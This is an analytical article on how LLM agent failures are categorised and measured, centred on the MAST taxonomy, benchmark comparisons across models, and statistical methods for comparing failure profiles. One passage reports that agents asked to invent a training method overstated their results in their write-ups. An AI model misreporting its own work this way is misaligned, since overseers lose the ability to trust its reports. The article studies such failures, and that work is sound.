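Premature termination and unawareness of termination conditions were much more common in Kimi-K2's failed runs. In about a quarter of those runs, the agent also drifted off the task, often because a tool returned a minor error and it began debugging its own scripts instead of investigating the outage.

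Some of the failure labels describe behavior that is normal for this work. Step repetition appears in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, since an engineer may need to query the same metric several times to see if a service is recovering. Gemini repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, and may sometimes have failed because it didn't check again. So if a stronger model repeats fewer steps on such tasks, that isn't necessarily an improvement.

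The study sorts failure modes into fatal and recoverable ones, but puts incorrect verification, the strongest predictor of failure for all three models, in both groups. It does the same with reasoning-action mismatch. A fault can fit both descriptions if it is fairly common in successful runs and much more common in failed ones. For Gemini, the study reports a "52 percent increase" in incorrect verification between successful and failed runs. This is probably a difference in percentage points. Jha and colleagues, from the same research group, found that the lowest rates of incorrect verification for any model were 14% of successful runs and 66% of failed ones, a difference of 52 points.

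The Berkeley paper also calls some failures fatal, on weaker evidence. It counts information withholding as fatal because this failure appeared almost exclusively in failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, but the percentages correspond to one failed run for each system.

The meaning of "inter-agent misalignment" is also unclear here, because the traces come from a single agent working with tools. Sebin and colleagues broaden the category to cover how agents talk "to each other or the environment". A single agent can drift off a task, act against its own reasoning or fail to ask a human for clarification, but it cannot withhold information from another agent or ignore another agent's input. The 94% rate of reasoning-action mismatch for GPT-OSS-120B therefore does not measure coordination between agents, although the mismatch falls under inter-agent misalignment in MAST.

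Despite these problems, the results fit a change in the mix of failure modes better than a uniform decline. Between GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini, the number of modes per failed trace fell by about half. If every mode had fallen by the same proportion, reasoning-action mismatch would have dropped from 94% to 46% and loss of history from 24% to 12%. They dropped to 31% and zero instead, so the other modes combined must have fallen by less than half.

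Incorrect verification was probably one of these. If the 66% that Jha and colleagues report is Gemini's rate, incorrect verification makes up about a quarter of the labels in Gemini's failed runs. For GPT-OSS-120B, it would make up only 18% of the labels even at a rate of 94%, the highest for any model. These estimates assume that both publications describe the same or very similar runs.

### Newer models on similar outages

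Newer models still struggle with this work. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA*, published in May 2026, tested them on 59 Kubernetes incidents, 19 of them new and kept private. Every model used the same software, could take up to 100 turns, and attempted each incident three times. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47%, GPT-5.5 scored 46% and Qwen3.7 Max scored 42%.

ITBench-AA scores answers much more strictly than recall does, so these scores don't mean that newer models do worse than Gemini-3-Flash with its 75.5% recall. An agent gets nothing unless it names every true cause, and it loses points for each false one. An agent that names two of an outage's three causes has 67% recall but scores zero. An agent that names the only cause along with a false one has 100% recall but scores 50%.

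The stricter scoring also reveals when models name wrong causes alongside the right one. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated for too long tended to list symptoms as causes, or to blame the mechanism that had introduced the fault for the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns. In the earlier study, naming an extra cause did not reduce recall, so such an answer could still count as a success.

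The ITBench-AA results have no MAST labels. When a system lists too many causes, an annotator might label the failure as incorrect verification, or as disobeying the task specification, since the task asks for the smallest set of causes. The results therefore don't show whether verification's share of failures has continued to grow.

### Five models in the same escape rooms

*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models in a true multi-agent system whose agents solve puzzles in text-based escape rooms. An observer picks out the real clue among fakes, a solver works out the mathematics or code problem in it, and an item manager uses the answer to adjust an instrument such as a clock or thermometer. In the hardest rooms, a planner decides the order of the puzzles, because solving one can permanently lock another. The software generates every room together with its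 correct answers, so it can label each action as right or wrong without a human or a language model.

All five models attempted the same 200 rooms, with and without tools for converting units. The table gives the percentage of rooms each model solved, followed by its success rates for individual actions.

| Base model | Rooms solved | Choose next puzzle | Find real clue | Solve clue | Use tool | Compute new reading | Confirm puzzle is solved | All actions |
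|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0 | 94.8 | 99.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 98.9 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.8 | 100.0 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 97.0 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.5 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 80.5 | 64.9 | 60.1 | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 65.6 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 67.0 | 53.3 | 99.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 71.3 | 63.2 | 41.5 | 98.4 | 78.3 |

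Ma and colleagues conclude that stronger models do not reduce all kinds of failure equally. GPT-5.4 solved more rooms than the older GPT-4.1 but was worse at choosing the next puzzle. It solved only 0.3% of the hardest rooms, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8.

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest success rate for individual actions but solved the second-highest number of rooms. Much of this contrast comes from formatting errors. The paper counts invalid output separately when it breaks failures down by action, and by that count DeepSeek-R1 never chose the wrong clue, so its failures when choosing clues must all have been badly formatted answers. About a third of its formatting errors occurred in puzzles that the team solved anyway. A profile based on failed actions would therefore make DeepSeek-R1 look like the least reliable model.

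The agents almost never made a mistake when they confirmed that a puzzle was solved, but this check is so easy that the result is only weak evidence against the idea that verification is hardest for strong models. The agent only has to see whether the clue and the instrument have disappeared from the room, and its prompt gives step-by-step instructions for doing so. The software also fixes the order of the other actions, so agents have little opportunity to stop too early or repeat steps.

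When Ma and colleagues matched the failed actions to MAST, they had to add two categories. Agent capability covers reasoning errors and falling for a fake clue or instrument. Error propagation covers any failure after the first in a puzzle, whatever the agent did wrong. Reasoning errors and propagated errors were the most common failures with every model, though propagation is common partly because it is defined so broadly.

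MAST has no mode for getting a calculation wrong, one of the main ways these agents fail, so a capability category was needed. This supports the view that many failures come from the model. The matching rules can also classify a model's weakness as an organisational failure. If the planner picks a puzzle that leads to a dead end, the rules count this as task derailment, a form of inter-agent misalignment, even though the planner makes the choice alone and has all the information it needs.

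The escape rooms, however, are unusually favourable to this view. Each agent has a small, well-defined job and passes on its results in a fixed format, so many organisational faults have little chance to occur. The puzzles are mostly mathematics, code and unit conversion. Reasoning errors might well make up a smaller share of failures in a loosely organised team writing software.

### Where the mix changes and where it stays the same

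Several other studies from 2026 compared models of different strength, mostly with their own failure categories. Their results show that the shares of different failure types can change with the model, but not all of them show a shift towards verification failures.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) comes closest to finding that each type of failure makes up the same share of the total whichever model is used. It examined 800 research analyses by eight combinations of model and agent software for 45 failure patterns. Claude Opus 4.8 had 1,396 failures and Qwen3.7-Max had 1,818, but many of the same patterns were among the ten most common for all eight combinations. Engineering problems made up only 7.9% of all failures. One of the five most frequent patterns was letting a critical flaw through instead of stopping to deal with it. The models were fairly close in ability, and perhaps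 all of them were past the stage where agents mostly fail by breaking down.

Studies with a wider range of models do show that stage. In *WorldBench* (2026), which tests agents in several languages, the smallest models most often failed because they ran out of steps. This caused 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures, the highest share. Stronger models most often failed by giving a wrong output, though unwanted changes to other data remained a substantial problem for all of them. This difference is consistent with a shift towards verification failures, since a wrong output is more like an unnoticed error than a loop is. However, the wrong-output category doesn't show whether the agent checked its answer.

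Failures can also move to a later stage of the task. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tracked agents through checkpoints in long computer security tasks. Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before it had observed the state of the system it was working on. Gemini 3.7 usually got that far but often failed afterwards. Fixing the older model's main obstacle would therefore help the newer one less, even if their overall success rates were similar.

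*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which ran six models in three frameworks, makes the strongest claim for the importance of the model. Stronger models tended to leave out tool calls they should have made, while weaker ones made the wrong calls. Each model's failure profile varied by less than two to three percentage points between frameworks, and the paper concludes that these profiles are properties of the model.

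That conclusion probably holds only for frameworks that organise the work in similar ways. Two of the three, LlamaIndex and LangChain, are general toolkits for connecting a model to tools, and they differ from each other far less than ChatDev and MetaGPT do. Changing the model from CodeLlama to Qwen raised verification's share of labels in MetaGPT but lowered it in ChatDev.

Elaborate software around an agent can create failures even for strong models. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) gave coding agents simple and more demanding sets of instructions. Under the demanding ones, 25 of the 26 failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B were format violations. The models usually understood the task but added explanations where the software expected only code. Very small models, by contrast, often edited the wrong file under the simple instructions. A better model would help with the wrong-file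 edits, but the format violations are at least as easy to fix by relaxing the format.

The conjecture about better models is therefore probably right in a limited sense. Stronger models still fail, and some of their failures come from the framework. But in the frameworks studied, the mix of failures changed as models improved. The 44% figure for system design issues dates from when agents often repeated themselves, lost track of the conversation or failed to stop at the right time, so it is a poor estimate of what share of a current system's failures a redesign could prevent.

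Better prompts alone improved ChatDev by 9.4 percentage points, and changing its structure improved it by 15.6. Sebin and colleagues mistakenly attribute the larger gain to prompt engineering. They write that prompt engineering brought improvements of only up to about 15.6%, while structural changes brought up to 53%, and they recommend structural changes.

### Models from the second half of 2026

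The most detailed analysis of failures by recent models covers single agents. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in 22 combinations with seven harnesses (the software that runs an agent). It automatically generated tasks, explained the resulting failures and grouped those with the same cause.

Some of the groups closely resemble MAST modes. GPT-5.4-nano, GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 sometimes planned a necessary action but never carried it out, which an annotator could label as a reasoning-action mismatch. Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max sometimes kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file. Much newer models therefore still have faults of this kind, although the study doesn't measure whether they are more or less common than in 2025.

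Most specific failures did not carry over from one combination to another. Four of the nine pairs that differed only in harness or model version shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs. Only three of those nine pairs differed in model version, so the result is better evidence about changing the harness than about upgrading the model.

GLM-5 had 35 groups of failures and its successor GLM-5.2 had six, but the two models did not face the same tests because the search adapted to each agent as it went along. Huang and colleagues warn that these counts are not matched comparisons. They did run 15 combinations on the same five environments, with 18 trials each, and found failure rates from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano. These overall rates show which agents failed more often, but not how they failed.

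The researchers also checked whether failures recurred on new tasks with the same suspected trigger. They had enough new tasks to judge 94 failures. About half of these never recurred, and only 20 recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks. A failure profile based on a few dozen tasks may therefore consist largely of mistakes that would not appear in another sample of tasks, even with the same model.

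Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested still newer models on its own work. None of the six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In the previous round, published in October as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

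The weaknesses Hong describes are mostly failures of judgment. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found a similar problem when they asked agents to invent a new training method. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human method, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Both studies suggest that even very capable models are poor judges of their own work, as we would expect from the shift towards verification.

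Grades for finished work do not provide a failure profile, because they can't show how often an agent repeated steps or lost information, or whether a message from another agent would have prevented an error. No published study seems to assign MAST labels to a multi-agent system running on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or similar models, or to run the original seven systems with several generations of models.

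Such a study would not cost much. Ma and colleagues spent $394 on the model calls for all 5,200 of their traces, and their software can label new runs at no extra cost. Rerunning ChatDev and MetaGPT on ProgramDev-v2 with a current model would test the Berkeley conjecture more directly. At the average prices that Cemri and colleagues paid for their LLM annotator, labelling 100 traces from each would cost about $460.

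## Telling a real difference from noise

Two batches of runs from the same system will rarely have the same failure profile. Agents behave differently from run to run, a benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, and annotators make mistakes. A researcher who attributes a difference to the framework, the task or the model has to show that it is larger than this variation would produce. Samples of 30 traces are usually too small for that, and parts of the Berkeley data need checking before anyone tests them for differences.

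### How precisely a sample measures a rate

Suppose an annotator marks a mode in 6 of 30 traces. The observed prevalence is 20%, but the system's long-run prevalence could easily be 12% or 30%. The Wilson interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ traces, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

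For 6 of 30 traces, the interval is (0.264 ± 0.157) / 1.128, or about 10% to 37%. For 20 of 100, it is 13% to 29%. More than tripling the number of traces narrows the interval only from 28 percentage points to 16.

The formula also works for counts of zero, which are common with rare failure modes. A mode that appears in none of 30 traces could still occur in up to 11% of runs. Duminică's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Interaction Pattern-Based Fault Localization in Multi-Agent Systems*, which uses the Berkeley traces, reports the same kind of interval for an even smaller sample. A language model judged that 2 of 9 flagged passages in failed HyperAgent runs contained the original fault, compared with none of 9 random passages. The intervals are 6% to 55% and 0% to 30%, so Duminică treats the result as inconclusive.

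Comparing two systems requires an interval for the difference between their rates. If a failure mode appears in 6 of 30 traces from one system and 12 of 30 from another, the difference is 20 points, with an approximate interval from −3 to 43, so even a doubling could be chance. With 20 of 100 traces and 40 of 100, the difference is the same, but the interval runs from 8 to 32 points.

### Why a chi-square test on labels misleads

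Labels from the same trace are not independent, because one bad loop can produce labels for step repetition, for not knowing when to stop and for disobeying the task specification. Comparing whole profiles with a chi-square test on the label counts for each category therefore violates the test's assumption that every label is an independent observation.

In this invented example, every looping trace receives those three labels, and every other trace receives one verification label.

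| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a loop | 10 | 5 |
| Other traces | 20 | 25 |
| System design labels | 30 | 15 |
| Task verification labels | 20 | 25 |

A chi-square test on the labels gives a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise only 3% of the time if the systems were alike. The same test on the traces gives 0.14. The only difference between the systems is five extra looping runs, each of which the first test counts three times.

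Dependence between labels can also make the test miss a real difference. If two modes rarely occur in the same trace, their counts may vary less than the test assumes.

### Resampling tasks and comparing matched runs

A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks avoids this problem. If both systems ran the same tasks, the procedure is:

1. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some tasks will appear twice and others not at all.
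2. For each drawn task, take all the traces from both systems with all their labels.
3. Calculate both profiles and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Resampling keeps labels from the same trace together, and also keeps together multiple runs of the same task. It works for label shares as well as prevalences. It does not work for a failure mode with no labels, because every resample will also have none, so the Wilson interval is better in that case.

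*MASIF* uses this kind of bootstrap to test whether correcting one faulty step rescues a failed run. The researchers restored each run to just before the fault, then continued it once with the original step and once with a corrected one. For MetaGPT on MMLU, correction raised the rescue rate by 46 percentage points, with an interval from 33 to 60. For AG2 on school mathematics, the estimated increase was 7 points, with an interval from −3 to 18, so correction may have had no effect.

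The runs that continued with the original step show how much results vary by chance. About 42% of AG2's failed mathematics runs succeeded when the software resumed them unchanged. Only 37% of Magentic-One's successful runs on GAIA succeeded again. Duminică found similar variation in HyperAgent, which solved one software issue in 115 of 186 attempts with the same model. A profile based on one run per task includes this variation.

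When two systems ran the same tasks, a researcher can also compare them task by task. McNemar's test does this for a single failure mode. It counts only the tasks where exactly one system shows the mode, and tests whether the split between the two systems is more uneven than 50/50 chance would plausibly produce.

In the CodeLlama runs, missing or incomplete verification appears in 67 ChatDev traces and 55 MetaGPT traces, out of 100 each. If MetaGPT's 55 tasks are all among ChatDev's 67, the tasks where only one system has the failure split 12 to 0, and the p-value is 0.0005. If the two sets overlap as little as possible, the split is 45 to 33, and the p-value is about 0.2. The published totals fit both cases, so telling them apart requires labels for individual traces. Some differences are large enough that the overlap doesn't matter. Disobeying the task specification appears in 76 ChatDev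 traces and 94 MetaGPT traces, and the p-value is below 0.002 whatever the overlap.

A permutation test can check whether two systems' whole failure profiles differ by more than chance. It first measures the distance between the profiles, for instance as the share of labels that would have to change for them to match. It then swaps the two systems' traces on a random half or so of the tasks, measures the distance again, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the profiles differ.

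The comparison with shuffled data is necessary because this distance is never zero in practice. If the 14 modes occurred independently at the published rates, with three labels per trace, two batches of 30 traces from one system would typically differ by about 17% of their labels, so a 15% gap between two profiles of that size would mean very little. The 55% gap between ChatDev and MetaGPT with Qwen, based on 100 traces each and only three categories, is far larger than chance would produce.

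### Testing fourteen modes at once

A researcher who tests all 14 failure modes at the usual 5% level has about a 50% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent and the systems are identical. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a difference in any one mode counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0036.

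The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/14, the second with 0.05 × 2/14, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006 and 0.010 and the rest are large, Bonferroni accepts one result and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts three. In exchange, the researcher tolerates an average of about 5% false differences among those accepted.

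Pitre and colleagues apply this procedure to all 252 tests in their comparison of debate designs. Without it, they could have expected around a dozen positive results by chance. They also allow for errors that cluster by question, which makes their null results for roles and team size more credible than a simple comparison of averages would.

Duminică used the procedure when searching the Berkeley traces for short sequences of actions that are more common in failed runs. The three top-ranked sequences all passed for MetaGPT, one passed for ChatDev, and none passed for AG2 or HyperAgent. Yet when Duminică resampled the traces, each framework's top sequence nearly always stayed first. A sequence can rank first every time because it is common in both successful and failed runs, so a stable ranking is not evidence of a difference.

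### The table of successful and failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* has a table showing how often each mode occurs in successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. It gives only percentages, but they fit 10 successful and 20 failed runs of ChatDev, and 12 and 18 of MetaGPT. One run therefore changes a cell by 5 to 10 percentage points. These are the counts behind the percentages:

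| Failure mode | ChatDev, 10 successful | ChatDev, 20 failed | MetaGPT, 12 successful | MetaGPT, 18 failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disobey role specification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step repetition | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Loss of conversation history | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conversation reset | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
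| Fail to ask for clarification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task derailment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information withholding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignored other agent's input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Premature termination | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No or incomplete verification | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Incorrect verification | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| All labels | 10 | 27 | 13 | 24 |

Cemri and colleagues count both unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding among the "fatal" failure modes. ChatDev has only two labels for unawareness of termination conditions, both in failed runs. Because two thirds of the 30 runs failed, two labels assigned at random would both land in failed runs 44% of the time, and the single withholding label would land in a failed run 67% of the time.

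Each failure mode has the same total in both systems, so the labels seem to be copies of one set. If so, the MetaGPT columns only divide the same labels between a different set of successes and failures, and they are not a second confirmation.

The paper also finds that failed runs have more labels. For ChatDev, the averages are 1.35 labels per failed run and 1.0 per successful run. In the public label file, ChatDev run 8 has at least eight labels, including those for information withholding and premature termination. If the table uses the same labels, these are the sample's only labels for those two modes, so the run must have failed. The other 19 failed runs then have at most 19 labels, no more per run than the successful ones. One run is enough to produce the whole difference, and it is impossible to tell which of its eight or more faults caused the failure.

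The table does support the claim that successful runs contain faults, since it lists 10 fault labels across ChatDev's 10 successful runs. *MASIF*, which has a larger sample, also found local errors in 54.3% of 258 successful runs, compared with 75.2% of 1,570 failed ones. The confidence intervals are 48% to 60% and 73% to 77%, so the gap is too large to be sampling noise. But *MASIF* pools nine combinations of system and benchmark with very different success rates. HyperAgent, for example, contributes 223 failures and no successes, so part of the gap may reflect which systems failed more often.

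### When the annotator creates the difference

An annotator's sensitivity is the share of real faults that it marks, and its specificity is the share of absent faults that it correctly leaves unmarked. Cemri and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.77 for their LLM annotator, along with a precision of 0.833 and an accuracy of 0.94. Together these imply a specificity of about 0.97. If the two error rates are known, one can estimate the true prevalence from the observed one:

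$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.97, an observed rate of 20% corrects to (0.20 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.97 − 1), or 23%. The interval for 6 of 30 traces widens from 10–37% to 9–46%. It should be wider still, because the sensitivity is also an estimate. The human-labelled set has only 21 traces, which at these rates would contain about 46 real faults. Even if all of those faults had been used to estimate the sensitivity, it could be anywhere from 63% to 87%.

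The correction is least reliable for rare modes. Information withholding has an observed prevalence of about 2.5%, and the formula gives a slightly negative corrected prevalence. A false alarm rate of 3% alone could account for all of its labels. The annotator is probably more accurate on this mode than on average, but the published figures don't include error rates for individual modes.

If the annotator's error rates are the same for both systems, they shrink real differences in prevalence but do not create false ones. At these values, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 15. A false difference appears when the annotator is better at reading one system's traces than the other's. Suppose a failure mode occurs in 40% of runs in both systems, and the annotator's specificity is 0.97 for both. If it catches 90% of cases in one system's short traces and 60% in the other's long ones,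 it will report prevalences of 38% and 26%. Collecting more data makes this false gap more likely to test as significant, and with 200 traces per system a standard test would usually find it so.

Trace lengths differ greatly in the Berkeley data. Annotation cost, which depends on length, averaged $0.37 for an AppWorld trace and $4.14 for an OpenManus trace. Long traces can be harder to label. In *MASIF*, evidence spread over a long stretch of the run was one of three main sources of missed and disputed errors. A comparison between AppWorld and OpenManus is therefore especially vulnerable to distortion from trace length. Length should distort a comparison between ChatDev and MetaGPT less, because their traces cost similar amounts to annotate, $2.13 and $2.45 on average.

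The annotator's instructions can have the same effect. Pitre and colleagues compared 500 successful debates with 2,277 failed ones. Persistent wrong framing, where agents keep a mistaken interpretation after someone corrects it, appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both. But the prompt for annotating failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones did not reveal the outcome. The annotator found communication errors in 35% of successes and 18% of failures, mostly because the prompt for successes led it to flag minor problems that it did not flag with the other prompt. The researchers therefore interpret only the large gaps. The Berkeley table avoids this problem because its annotator did not know the outcome of any run.

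Agreement figures also depend on who checks the annotator. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a measurement system for agents on reasoning tasks, a language model's error labels for 60 runs agreed with one person's 84.5% of the time and with another's 91.5%. If different people validated the annotator on two systems, a gap of that size would not be evidence that the systems differ. A language model's own labels may also be inconsistent. Pitre and colleagues had a language model label premature consensus twice in the same 304 debates, with nearly identical definitions, and the two sets of labels agreed on 81% of the debates.

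In a careful comparison, the researcher uses the same annotator and prompt for both systems, hides the outcomes, and has the same people label a random sample of traces from each system. The researcher can then estimate the annotator's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system and correct each failure rate before comparing the two.

### What is known about the released labels

None of these methods help if the labels are wrong, and some of the public labels may be copies. In Stanford AIMS Lab's version, the 14 failure modes occur at the same average rate of 0.0881 in AppWorld, OpenManus and HyperAgent, and at 0.1544 in both ChatDev and MetaGPT with GPT-4o.

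Labels can differ even when their averages are equal. The per-mode counts are stronger evidence, but they cover only 30 runs each of ChatDev and MetaGPT. For AppWorld, OpenManus and HyperAgent, the published averages show only that the totals match.

At least one published comparison cannot come from these labels. MetaGPT's 100-run samples with Claude and GPT-4o seem to have 244 labels each, but in the paper's chart GPT-4o has fewer failures in all three categories, so its total should be lower. Either the chart used other labels, or somebody changed the labels before Stanford AIMS Lab copied them.

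If every matching total comes from copying, the data contain five copies of a set of 37 labels and three copies of a set of 244. The surplus copies contain 636 labels, about 13% of all the labels used to calculate the headline shares. That is enough to shift the 44/32/24 split by several points, but not to overturn it.

Public copies of the file also differ in at least one place. For ChatDev's run 8, one copy marks the failure mode "ignoring another agent's input" as present, and another marks it as absent. The table of successful and failed runs has no labels for this mode, so it matches only the second copy.

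Later papers describe the traces inconsistently too. *MASIF* counts 223 failed HyperAgent runs in the data it took from Berkeley, but Cemri and colleagues list only 30 HyperAgent runs, of which Duminică counts 16 as successes. *MASIF* also lists ChatDev and MetaGPT runs on the MMLU benchmark, where the Berkeley paper reports only AG2. A mislabelled row or a different version of the data could explain these discrepancies, but the published descriptions do not give enough detail to tell.

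Anyone who downloads the file can check for copied labels in a few minutes by lining up two systems' traces in order and comparing all 14 values for each trace. If every row matches, the labels are copies. If only the totals for each failure mode match, somebody may have copied the labels and reordered them. Missing annotations also need checking, because the current file records them as null, and software that reads null as zero will count an unlabelled trace as faultless. Work that uses only the raw logs and outcomes, such as Duminică's search for action sequences, does not depend on these labels.

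Only the last round of human labels can be used directly to estimate the annotator's error on the current failure modes. The researchers revised the taxonomy between rounds, from 18 modes to 17 and finally 14, and the same code can mean different things in different rounds.

### How many traces are enough

How many failures to sample depends on whether the aim is to find out which failures occur or to measure how often they do. For the first aim, Pitre and colleagues drew random samples from their 3,211 failed debates and counted how many of their 26 most detailed labels appeared at least once.

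| Traces sampled | Detailed labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty traces were also enough to find all the broader categories. The last few detailed labels took so long to find because they are very rare. Misreading a tool's output, for example, occurs in only 14 of the 3,211 debates.

Estimating how often a failure mode occurs takes many more traces than observing it once. If a mode has prevalence $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent traces is $1 - (1-p)^n$. The next table compares the traces needed for a 95% chance of seeing a mode with those needed to estimate its prevalence to within a quarter of its true value, such as 15% to 25% for a mode at 20%.

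| Prevalence | Example | Traces to see it once | Traces to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | Step repetition, Berkeley data | 5 | 70 |
| 20% | Invented | 14 | 250 |
| 2.5% | Information withholding, Berkeley data | 119 | 2,400 |
| 0.4% | Misread tool output, debates | 690 | 14,000 |

These numbers assume perfect labels. With a false alarm rate of 3%, an LLM annotator would mark a failure mode once or twice in 50 traces even if it never occurred, so somebody should read the flagged traces before concluding that a rare failure exists.

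Comparing two systems takes even more traces. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in prevalence from 20% to 40%, a researcher needs about 80 traces per system. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290. With a Bonferroni correction for 14 failure modes, these numbers grow to about 140 and 520. Running both systems on the same tasks can reduce these numbers if the systems tend to fail on the same tasks.

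ProgramDev-v2 has only 100 tasks, so 520 traces would mean running each task about five times. Repeated runs would average out much of the random variation between runs, but the researcher would need more tasks to learn how the systems behave on programs outside the set.

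## Checking whether the categories fit a new system

Larger samples and better tests only help if the labels fit the system under study. Someone who writes that MAST "generalises" may mean that annotators can apply its definitions of the 14 modes to traces from a new system, or that the new system's failures will split between the three categories in roughly the same 44/32/24 ratio. The first claim has some direct support, but the second needs separate evidence because the definitions could work well on a system whose failures split very differently.

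### What the test on two unseen systems measured

The Berkeley researchers derived MAST from five systems and then tried it on two new ones, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Agreement on the labels reached a kappa of 0.79, which is good evidence that the definitions make sense outside the systems they came from.

Kappa says very little about proportions, however. It compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate expected by chance, $p_e$:

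$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A failure mode could be a minor problem in one system and the main problem in another, with the same kappa for both. If two annotators each mark a mode in 20% of traces, they will agree on 68% of traces by chance, and a kappa of 0.79 means they agree on 93%. If they each mark it in 50% of traces, chance agreement is 50%, and the same kappa means they agree on just under 90%.

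Kappa also can't reveal failures that the taxonomy leaves out. Suppose half of a system's failures happen only because a web service is down. MAST has no mode for this, so two careful annotators will leave all 14 boxes empty for those runs, and every empty box counts as agreement. Kappa could be high even though the categories describe only half of the failures.

Researchers who reuse the definitions can easily carry over the proportions too, as Jha and colleagues did when they presented the Berkeley percentages as results for their own agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov are more careful, writing that a practitioner cannot infer from a system's architecture alone which of the 14 modes it is most likely to show.

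### Coding a sample freely and counting the leftovers

A more direct test of fit starts with the failures rather than the categories:

1. Draw a random sample of failed runs, and remove those where the task or the scoring was at fault.
2. Have annotators describe each failure in their own words before they look at MAST.
3. Have two people independently match each description to the MAST definitions. They should record whether one mode fits, several fit, one fits only if they stretch its definition, or none fits.
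4. Count the failures that fit no mode without stretching. These are the leftovers.
5. List the modes that cannot occur in this system.
6. Revise the categories if necessary, freeze them, and test them on new traces.

For the free descriptions, researchers can follow the procedure in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), a study of agents that write long research reports. Language models wrote a failure analysis of each case, then named and defined the kinds of failure in it. They compared each new kind with the existing list and added it only if nothing matched.

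Some failures will match more than one mode. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to match just three failures to MAST by hand, and one did not fit cleanly into a single mode.

Listing the modes that cannot occur in a system matters because a count of zero can be misleading. *Ask Your Advisor* points out that several inter-agent modes can occur only when agents communicate. An agent that never consults another cannot ignore its advice, so a count of zero does not show that it uses advice well. A failure profile should mark such modes as not applicable.

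In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, for example, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted MAST to single agents that operate websites and desktop software. They dropped the modes that need several agents, reinterpreted communication breakdowns as information lost between steps, and added a category for clicking the wrong control. They then applied the adapted version to 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. The agent had actually succeeded in 16 of these runs, the task was broken in seven, and the evidence was unclear in five, which left 122 genuine failures. They labelled only the earliest decisive failure in each run.

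| Category | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Broke the specification 18, looped without a new plan 20, relied on a feature that did not exist 5 | 43 (35%) |
| Execution | Chose the wrong control 9, misused a tool 6, lost earlier information 2 | 17 (14%) |
| Verification and feedback | Repeated an action that had no effect 36, stopped too early 8, checked badly or not at all 4 | 48 (39%) |
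| Outside these categories | | 6 (5%) |
| Ambiguous | | 8 (7%) |

Only 5% of the failures fit none of the adapted categories, so the categories cover these agents well. However, the categories were hard to apply consistently. Agreement between two language models had a kappa of 0.71 on whether the agent had really failed, but only 0.41 on the kind of failure.

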